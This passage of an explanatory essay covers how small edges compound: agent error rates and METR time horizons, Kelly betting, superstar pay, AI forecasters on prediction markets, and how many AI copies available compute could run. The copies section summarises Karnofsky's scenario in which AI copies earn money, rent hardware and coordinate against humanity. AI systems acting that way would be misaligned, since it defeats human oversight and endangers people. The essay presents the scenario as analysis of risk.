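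Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could have happened because the text in front of the model was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by rewriting the history. When they replaced every earlier answer with a correct one, accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Even the largest of these models showed this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

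"Thinking" models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing old turns from the history helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

In a final test, Sinha and colleagues had the models add up many numbers in a single turn and searched for the longest list that each got right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the chance of error was the same at every step and errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one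 per 1,900. Their step accuracies would then be 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference of 0.04 percentage points, and GPT-5 could complete a task five times as long at the same success rate.

Adding numbers is a very artificial task, and a model can in principle split a long sum into parts that it adds separately. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing better on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including one that simulates online shopping.

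### When errors multiply, and when systems repair them

Self-conditioning violates the first assumption and can greatly weaken the compounding. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every step. The chance of a clean run then drops below half at the 29th step, rather than at the 69th as it would with a constant 1% error rate. Halving the starting error rate but not the rise moves that point only to the 33rd step. In this case, a lower error rate on the first step, which is what a short test measures, helps little, and a slower rise in the error rate would help more.

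The second assumption, that systems never recover from mistakes, has the opposite effect and makes the horizon look too short. A system with 99% step accuracy that notices and undoes nine out of ten of its mistakes performs about as well as one with 99.9% accuracy, so its 50% horizon is near 693 steps instead of 69. If it undoes 95% of them, the horizon doubles again. A small difference in the ability to notice mistakes can therefore change the horizon as much as a small difference in step accuracy.

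These repairs depend on the mistake leaving a trace, such as a failed test or an error message. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an older version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. The newer models still struggled where they lacked clear feedback.

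A system's horizon, measured in steps, also depends on how forgiving the task is. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that success fell roughly geometrically with length, as the simple formula predicts, but at very different rates for different kinds of task. It fell fastest on a task called Cipher, where one misapplied edit near the start makes every later step wrong. Cipher was worse than the two comparable tasks for every model, and the structure of the task affected the decline almost as much as the choice of model.

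### A million steps without an error

An engineer who cannot make a model reliable enough can instead arrange the work so that errors get caught along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Under the simple formula, a system that didn't catch its errors would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of finishing.

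MAKER assigns every move to a fresh agent, so the agent has no growing record of earlier mistakes to imitate. Several model calls then vote on the move. Even a simple voting rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins, solved the puzzle perfectly. To see why this works, suppose single answers are right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and there is only one plausible wrong move. The wrong move then gets three votes first about once in 100 million steps, so MAKER solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time.

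If single answers are right 99% of the time instead, the system makes about ten errors over the full run and its chance of finishing is roughly one in 30,000. This small difference in step accuracy turns almost certain success into almost certain failure, although the weaker system could still finish reliably with more votes per step, which would cost more. The independence assumption did not hold perfectly in the experiment. A few steps needed many more votes than the rest, which is a sign of correlated errors.

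The method depends on several features of the puzzle. The position of the disks contains everything an agent needs to know, a known recipe gives the next move, and agents that agree produce the same move, so a program can count their votes. Writing a legal strategy or designing a drug has none of these features, and breaking such work into tiny steps does little for an agent that doesn't know what the steps are. Two good lawyers may suggest different openings, and a wrong first decision may go unnoticed for months. Debugging a large program is an intermediate case. The individual edits are small, but the engineer often has to take one step to find out what the next one is, and has to remember why earlier repairs failed.

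### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely come with a list of steps, so researchers measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as the human time increases. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

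The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life. If that is one hour, the agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the formula of Sinha and colleagues with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. If horizons double every seven months, a task that agents complete half the time today should reach 80% success in about a year and 99% in about three and a half years.

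Measured horizons shrink faster at high success rates than a constant failure rate would predict. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), whereas a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. So the agents failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would predict. Ord concluded in February 2026 that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute having got this far, declines as a task goes on.

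A less interesting explanation is that some tasks suit an agent and others don't. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result every time. When tasks differ this much, the easy ones are overrepresented among the successes at long durations, so the average failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

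Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual success curve cannot distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a comparable two-hour task once. Two runs at one-hour tasks should then both succeed as often as a single run at two-hour tasks does, even if some tasks are much harder than others. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, both runs succeeded more often than this. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means the risk of failure grows faster than in proportion to a task's length, the opposite of what a declining hazard rate would produce.

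The result is fragile. In METR's newer data, it appears for most leading models, but it disappears for all of them when Zhao includes only tasks with directly measured human completion times. Zhao also cannot tell whether errors accumulate within tasks or longer tasks are harder per minute. Still, the result is a reason to trust the simple formula less. With the typical estimate from the newer data, halving the underlying risk of failure would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 58 percent rather than doubling it, so a small edge would still compound, but less strongly.

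### METR's time horizons in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. More recent growth has been faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon considered that much too conservative.

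The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the test and few hard tasks were left to measure its limits. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that no task is longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Since May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR has labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The test could hardly distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon, though the two might be very different in practice.

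METR responded on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

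Higher success rates matter more for work that nobody checks. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on Gary Marcus's newsletter, puts the reliability needed for unattended commercial use at 95% to 99.9%, while 50% can be very useful to a developer who reviews the output and discards the failures. If the failure rate were constant, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 53 minutes at 95% and one minute at 99.9%. These figures are probably too high, since measured 80% horizons are shorter than the constant-rate model predicts. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

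Other criticisms concern how time horizons are measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult the tasks are for AI and found little difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. An advance from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the shape of the fitted curve almost guarantees an exponential trend, because solving one more task moves a model further along a logarithmic scale. The curve does affect the size of each jump, but not how steadily developers release better models. The trend is also more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible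 systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The most important doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are new to the project, so someone who knew the code would often be faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon more than doubled in seven months.

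But the same figures look much worse at a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. METR's chart gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

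The two results are compatible if many real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a fifth of all jobs, long or short, involve something an agent cannot do, its overall success rate cannot rise above 80%, however reliable its individual steps become. OpenAI's breakdown is consistent with this explanation, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task would have cut success from 46% to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. On work like this, an agent gains less from a slightly lower error rate per step than from learning to do the kinds of task it currently fails.

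## How does a small edge grow through repeated contests and reinvestment?

Over many contests, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so a slightly better competitor becomes more and more likely to finish ahead. If the winner can also put its gains into the next contest, its lead also grows much faster.

### From one game to ten thousand

Elo ratings make the effect of repetition easy to calculate. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game is

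E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Gwern applies the formula to an imaginary match between Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, and the chess program Komodo, which had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. If Komodo wins 94% of games and loses the rest, it wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. Carlsen would win one game in 17 but only one match in 500.

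Draws are common in top-level chess, so an expected score is not the probability of winning. A score of 0.94 could mean 94 wins and six losses in every 100 games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. In the second case Carlsen would never win a match. The two ratings also come from different pools, one of human players and one mostly of programs, and Elo differences are strictly comparable only within a pool. Neither problem casts much doubt on who would win. But odds of more than 15 to one are not a small edge, so the example is little help in understanding what happens when two players are nearly equal.

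The table below starts from smaller advantages. It assumes independent games with no draws, and it uses odd numbers of games so that one player always finishes ahead.

| Chance of winning one game | Rating lead | Chance of finishing ahead after 101 games | After 1,001 games | After 10,001 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 7 points | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 52% | 14 points | 66% | 90% | over 99.99% |
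| 55% | 35 points | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 70 points | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A player who wins 52% of games still loses about a third of 101-game matches, but only about one in 30,000 matches of 10,001 games. This is because the better player's average lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical swing from luck grows only with its square root. Doubling the edge therefore helps as much as playing four times as many games.

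For a given expected score, draws make the stronger player more likely to win a match, because they reduce the effect of luck. A player who wins 12% of games, loses 8% and draws the rest still has an expected score of 0.52, but finishes ahead in about 79% of 101-game matches, compared with 66% without draws.

The assumption of independence matters more, because bets that tend to succeed or fail together provide much less protection against bad luck than independent ones. Suppose a trader's bets succeed 57% of the time in calm markets and 47% of the time in turbulent ones, and the two conditions are equally common, so that his average is 52%. If all 10,000 bets fall in a single turbulent period, he will almost certainly lose more of them than he wins.

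Over 10,000 games, a player with a 52% chance of winning each game is nearly certain to finish ahead, but only by about 5,200 wins to 4,800. If a single prize goes to whoever wins more games, the better player will almost certainly take all of it, but if each game has its own equal prize, that player earns only about 8% more than the opponent.

### Staking the winnings

Reinvestment increases the margin as well as the chance of being ahead. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how fast the margin can grow. He imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while others still offer even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time and will double his money with every game.

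If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything each time still produces the highest average winnings, but one error leaves the gambler with nothing. With a wire that is right 52% of the time, only about one gambler in 700 would have any money left after ten bets. The average is high because those few become very rich.

Kelly's solution was to stake a fixed fraction f of whatever capital the gambler has at the time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the chance of winning is p and the chance of losing is q, the average growth per bet, measured in natural logarithms, is

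g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

A gambler who bets repeatedly at even odds maximizes the long-run growth rate of his capital by staking a fraction f = p − q of it each time, where p is his chance of winning and q his chance of losing. With a 52% chance of winning, he should stake 52% − 48% = 4%, and his capital then grows by about 0.08% a bet. That is too little to notice over a week or two of betting, but after 10,000 bets his capital has typically grown about 3,000-fold.

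| Chance of winning each bet | Stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double the money | Typical gain after 10,000 bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | 3,466 | 7-fold |
| 52% | 4% | 0.08% | 866 | 3,000-fold |
| 53% | 6% | 0.18% | 385 | 66 million-fold |

For small edges, the growth rate is roughly half the square of p − q. Going from 51% to 52% doubles p − q and so quadruples the growth rate. A gambler with the smaller edge could match this by betting four times as often, since 40,000 bets at 51% produce about the same 3,000-fold gain as 10,000 bets at 52%. The number of rounds can matter as much as the size of the edge, so the edge alone doesn't determine the total gain.

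These are typical results, and individual ones vary enormously. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives a formula for the spread. Applied to the 52% gambler, it implies that about two-thirds of such gamblers would end with between 55 and 160,000 times their starting money, and about 2% would end with less than they started. Nearly all of that 2% would lose money despite winning more bets than they lost, because a 4% gain followed by a 4% loss leaves a gambler slightly worse off. He has to win more than 51% of his bets to break even.

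Staking too much can destroy a real advantage. Thorp, the mathematician who invented card counting at blackjack, calculates that a gambler with a 53% chance of winning each bet will eventually be ruined if he stakes more than about 12% of his money each time. With a 52% chance, the limit is about 8%. If a gambler with a 52% chance mistakenly believed it was 54%, he would stake about 8% to maximize his long-run growth, and that growth would be about zero.

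Staking too little is a much smaller mistake than staking too much. Thorp finds that a gambler with a 51% chance of winning each bet who follows Kelly's rule and stakes 2% of his money each time has a 92% chance of doubling his money at some point in 10,000 bets. Cutting the stake to 1.17% lowers that chance only to 91%.

Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets* describes John Pederson, a former restaurant cook in Detroit who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet against one another on future events. He then staked all of it on a celebrity saying a particular word on television, and lost everything. He may have had an edge on his earlier bets, but under Kelly's rule, staking everything makes sense only when a win is certain.

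Kelly's theory requires that the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary how much he bets. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. With a 52% chance of winning at even odds, he would make an average of $400 in 10,000 weeks. His edge is the same as before, but his gains add up instead of multiplying. Many real advantages are closer to this case. A slightly better surgeon saves a few more patients each year, but saving them does not make the surgeon better at the next operation.

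### How long a lead takes to double

A small edge can also compound very slowly. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 11%. The ratio between them rises by only about 0.9% a year (1.11/1.10), so the faster one is about 9% larger after ten years and takes about 77 years to become twice as large. By then both have grown more than a thousandfold, far more than the twofold gap between them.

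The same 0.9% would double a lead in 11 weeks if each round of growth took a day. A company whose rivals need six months to copy its method could not complete a yearly round in that time, but it could complete about 180 daily ones, which would make its lead about five times as large. This is one reason people who study AI risk care whether AI speeds up AI research, since faster research would fit more rounds into the time before rivals copy a method.

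A head start by itself does not compound. If one company is 10% larger than another and both grow by 10% a year, the first stays 10% larger, or one year ahead, however long they continue, although the absolute difference grows. For the ratio to grow, the leader needs a higher rate of return or shorter rounds of reinvestment. A larger company can sometimes achieve these because it can afford better equipment or attract better staff. But when returns diminish, the follower may grow faster, because it can still make the most profitable investments, which the leader has already made.

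### Large rewards for small differences

In what economists call winner-take-all markets, whoever is slightly better earns nearly the whole reward. Sherwin Rosen explained how this happens in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Customers don't usually consider several mediocre performances a good substitute for an excellent one, and technologies such as recording let one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. The economist Robert H. Frank gives the example of opera, where high-definition broadcasts from New York's Metropolitan Opera reach theatres around the world while local opera companies close.

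Imagine that a million people each want to buy one recording of an opera. Two singers have recorded it, the recordings cost the same, and everyone thinks one singer is 1% better. She sells a million copies and her rival sells none. Her income is a poor measure of what her talent adds, because without her recording the audience would have heard a performance only 1% worse.

Chief executives may be a real example. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Gabaix and Landier assume that a better executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more to a larger company. The largest companies therefore outbid the others for the executives who seem best. Gabaix and Landier then use 2004 data on executive pay and market value at large American companies to infer how much the executives' abilities must differ.

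In one model of executive pay, the differences in ability between top chief executives are tiny. If the 250th-largest company, worth about $25 billion, could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the country at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet in the same model, the best executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th. The basic reasoning holds regardless of the model's details. If a $25 billion company decides against paying an extra $25 million for a better executive, its board presumably expects the change to add less than 0.1% to the company's value.

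Gabaix and Landier measure talent as the market perceives it, and they accept that true differences in ability are surely greater. Frank makes the opposing case with a hypothetical company that earns $10 billion a year. If the better of two candidates would raise its earnings by 3%, choosing that candidate is worth $300 million. But Frank assumes the 3%, while Gabaix and Landier derive their figure from actual pay. Even if they assume that an executive affects only one year's earnings, the best one adds about 0.25%, a twelfth of Frank's figure. If executives do differ as much as Frank supposes, companies seem unable to tell in advance which ones are better.

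Pay can also change a lot when nobody's ability has changed. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay their chief executives twice as much as similar companies do, competition roughly doubles the pay of every chief executive. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later found that average company value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 and chief executives' pay fell by 28%, and that both then recovered. The executives probably didn't become much less talented for two years and then improve again, so the changes fit better with the idea that pay depends on how much money an executive controls.

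So a large reward need not mean a large effect. An AI model that is slightly better than its rivals could likewise win most of the customers while doing little for them that the second-best model could not have done. But the reward may have larger effects later if the winning company spends its revenue on more chips and researchers than its rivals can afford. A slightly better model this year could then leave the company with far more resources than its rivals next year.

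### Two AI bettors on Kalshi

Prediction markets provided an example of compounding in 2026. Hindustan Times reported that one of the developers behind Preseen, a start-up that builds AI forecasters, had turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Theo Summer, a co-founder. His money grew about 55,000-fold, which is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks.

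A return like that doesn't necessarily require extraordinary foresight. A gambler who sizes his bets by Kelly's rule and has a 53% chance of winning each one at even odds needs about 6,100 bets to multiply his money by 55,000, or about 200 bets a week for seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI can automate the search for mispriced markets and bet on hundreds of them every week, while a person might need several hours to find a few. The calculation is only illustrative, since most bets on Kalshi are not at even odds and many overlap in time. Summer may have had a much larger edge on fewer bets.

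FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, earned a much lower return on much more money. Hindustan Times reported in September that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio had grown by 6% since June, from $100,000. At that rate, its money would double in about three years. FutureSearch's system had finished fifth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which Preseen didn't reach the top five, so better forecasting by Preseen doesn't explain the difference in returns.

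Luck is one possible explanation. At fair odds, no betting strategy can have more than a one-in-55,000 chance of multiplying its stake by 55,000, because its average return would otherwise be positive. But if a million people tried, as many as 18 might succeed without any skill, and journalists would write about them. Hindustan Times ranked Summer's return sixth in Kalshi's history, so it was far from typical.

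One trader's winning streak on Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, shows how hard it can be to separate luck from skill. BTC-ECHO's *Polymarket-Trader erzielt Mega-Gewinn aus nur 16 Wetten* reported that he turned $12 into about $100,000 by winning 16 bets in a row on the price of Bitcoin, staking all his winnings each time. He credited patience and careful analysis. Sceptics compared his record to winning 16 coin tosses in a row, a one-in-65,536 chance. The Wall Street Journal, whose findings appear in Mint, analysed 1.6 million Polymarket accounts. If each account holder had bet on 16 coin tosses, about 24 would have won every one.

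Skill probably accounts for more of Summer's success. Preseen's system won a finance-only tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten, and that result wasn't picked out from among a million gamblers. But even a highly skilled bettor needs some luck to earn one of the highest returns in an exchange's history. Other people with the same edge may have lost their $35 in the first week, and we would probably never have heard of them.

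### When the market runs out

The size of the stake explains more of the difference between the two companies. In most prediction markets, a bettor who spots a wrong price can bet only a few thousand dollars before his own bets correct it. Kelly had noticed the same thing at the racetrack, where betting on an outcome with overly generous odds lowers those odds. A person with $35 can bet all of it on pricing errors so small that they would barely affect a $100,000 portfolio.

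My illustrative 53% bettor runs into this limit long before he reaches $1.94 million.

By then, under Kelly's rule, he would stake about $116,000 per bet. If each market can absorb only $5,000, he makes an average of $300 a bet, or $60,000 a week from 200 bets, whether he has $2 million or $2 billion. Once his capital passes about $83,000, it stops compounding and grows by the same average amount each week, as it does for the gambler with a weekly allowance. Summer must therefore have had a larger edge than this or found markets that could absorb much larger bets.

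Some markets are deeper. Futurism's *Man Bet Entire Life Savings of $342,195.63 That Elon Musk Would Fail* describes how the economist Alan Cole bet that Musk's campaign to cut US government spending would fall short. At its peak, his position was over 3% of a $12 million market. He won, but he made a 37% profit on a bet he had placed the year before, about half of one doubling.

A second 55,000-fold gain would bring Summer's money to about $108 billion. Total trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in April was $24.2 billion, according to Mint. Summer told Astral Codex Ten's interviewer that he couldn't repeat the first gain, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

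### When rivals copy the edge

Imitation is especially damaging to a small edge because growth depends on the square of p − q. If rivals cut a bettor's chance of winning from 53% to 51.5%, his edge halves but his growth rate falls by three-quarters. If he starts at 53% and his edge halves after every 1,000 bets, his money will typically grow about 11-fold in total, however long he continues. With a constant edge, it would typically grow 66 million-fold in the first 10,000 bets. Fees can eliminate the remaining edge. An exchange that charged four cents for every dollar staked would take all the expected profit of someone with a 52% chance at even odds.

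AI forecasting seems fairly easy to copy. Jeffrey Liang, who built the system that won the summer Metaculus Cup, told Hindustan Times that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Some advantages should last longer. Mantic, another forecasting start-up, gives its AI specialised paywalled data, which a rival can't get just by subscribing to the same language model.

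Profits remain uneven despite the competition. The Wall Street Journal's analysis found that 0.1% of Polymarket accounts had received 67% of the profits, nearly half a billion dollars. Kalshi says it has 2.9 unprofitable users for each profitable one. Michael Boss, a statistician and former professional poker player, makes 60 trades a minute on Kalshi. His success is consistent with a small edge repeated over many trades, although luck and larger starting capital also help to concentrate profits. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told The Straits Times that AI systems will soon dominate these markets, leaving ordinary investors little chance of a profit.

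Most of this money comes from other bettors, so even enormous profits may not change much outside the market, apart from making its prices somewhat more accurate. But a bettor whose edge is copied keeps what he has already won. Summer could lose his whole advantage on Kalshi and still have $1.94 million to invest elsewhere. If he and his rivals then earn the same percentage return, the ratio between their fortunes will stay the same as when his advantage ended.

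## What do many copies and more computing power add?

An AI forecaster can watch hundreds of betting markets at once because its owner can start another copy whenever there is work for one. A good human forecaster needs sleep, and training a second one takes years. With software, nearly all the expense comes before the first copy works, and each additional copy costs only the chips and electricity it uses. Because the copies are identical, an improvement to one is available to all, but they also tend to share blind spots.

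The benefit of extra copies depends mainly on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer and whether the copies fail on the same problems.

### The argument from numbers

Gwern's example of a society with millions of emulated brains assumed that the hardware existed. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that it would already exist, because whoever trained the first human-level AI would have needed enormous computing power. He imagines a system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Using a forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The amount of computation used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million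 copies working for a year each.

Karnofsky estimates that the copies would number over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more hardware. No single copy needs to be cleverer than a skilled person. But the conclusion in his title also depends on a separate assumption, that the copies would work together against humanity.

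Training a language model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it for a year. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running does. The computing power that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 60 trillion. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break produces about 1.6 billion a year, so the same computing power could run nearly 40,000 agents for a year. This estimate leaves out the computing power needed to process long documents, which can be considerable.

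The number of copies also depends on the size of the training run. The largest known run in a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and its hardware, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy needs as much computing power as he assumes, it would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a number between this and Karnofsky's estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system whose training resources could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the computer clusters projected for about 2027. He adds that slow software or the physical world may slow the copies down.

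The best models may be expensive to run, which would reduce the number of copies. Reasoning models get better answers by writing out long chains of thought before answering, and OpenAI's o3, in its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 per task. If long reasoning made each copy in Karnofsky's example 1,000 times as expensive to run, there would be 300,000 copies instead of 300 million.

That would still be more workers than Intel or Google employs. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the slowest of these rates, a $3,000 task would cost about $4 after three years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research showing that AI prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology.

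But falling prices do little to help the first developer that reaches a new level of ability, because it has to pay the initial price. By the time copies are cheap, rivals may have reached the same level. So the objection somewhat weakens the idea that the first human-level AI would outnumber everyone almost immediately, but it does much less to weaken the prediction that very large numbers of capable agents will soon exist.

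### How many agents could the world run?

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the world's new hardware could support. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that number by how many agents one chip can run at once.

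The chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so these agents would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of eight billion full-time workers.

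These figures count hours, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. They also combine the hardware of competing companies, so no single owner could direct all the agents. And there may not be enough work that customers will pay for. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

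Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips that handle long contexts better (a context is all the text a model has to take into account). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch's index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a context of 262,000 tokens. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but the next generation should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. Epoch therefore expects growth to slow. When it checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

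Demand for computing power may be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model. Most of this 40-fold range is due to context length, and agents tend to need long contexts, which reduce output. The article estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year, and companies would have to bid against each other for chips.

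Copying a model gives a company an advantage over a rival with an equally good model only if the company has more chips or needs fewer of them per copy. If its model costs 10% less to run than the rival's, the company can run about 11% more copies for the same money.

### Many attempts and a verifier

Suppose an AI finds a correct proof of some theorem in only one attempt out of 1,000. A verifier, meaning a test, proof checker or judge that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, makes even this poor success rate useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

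pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

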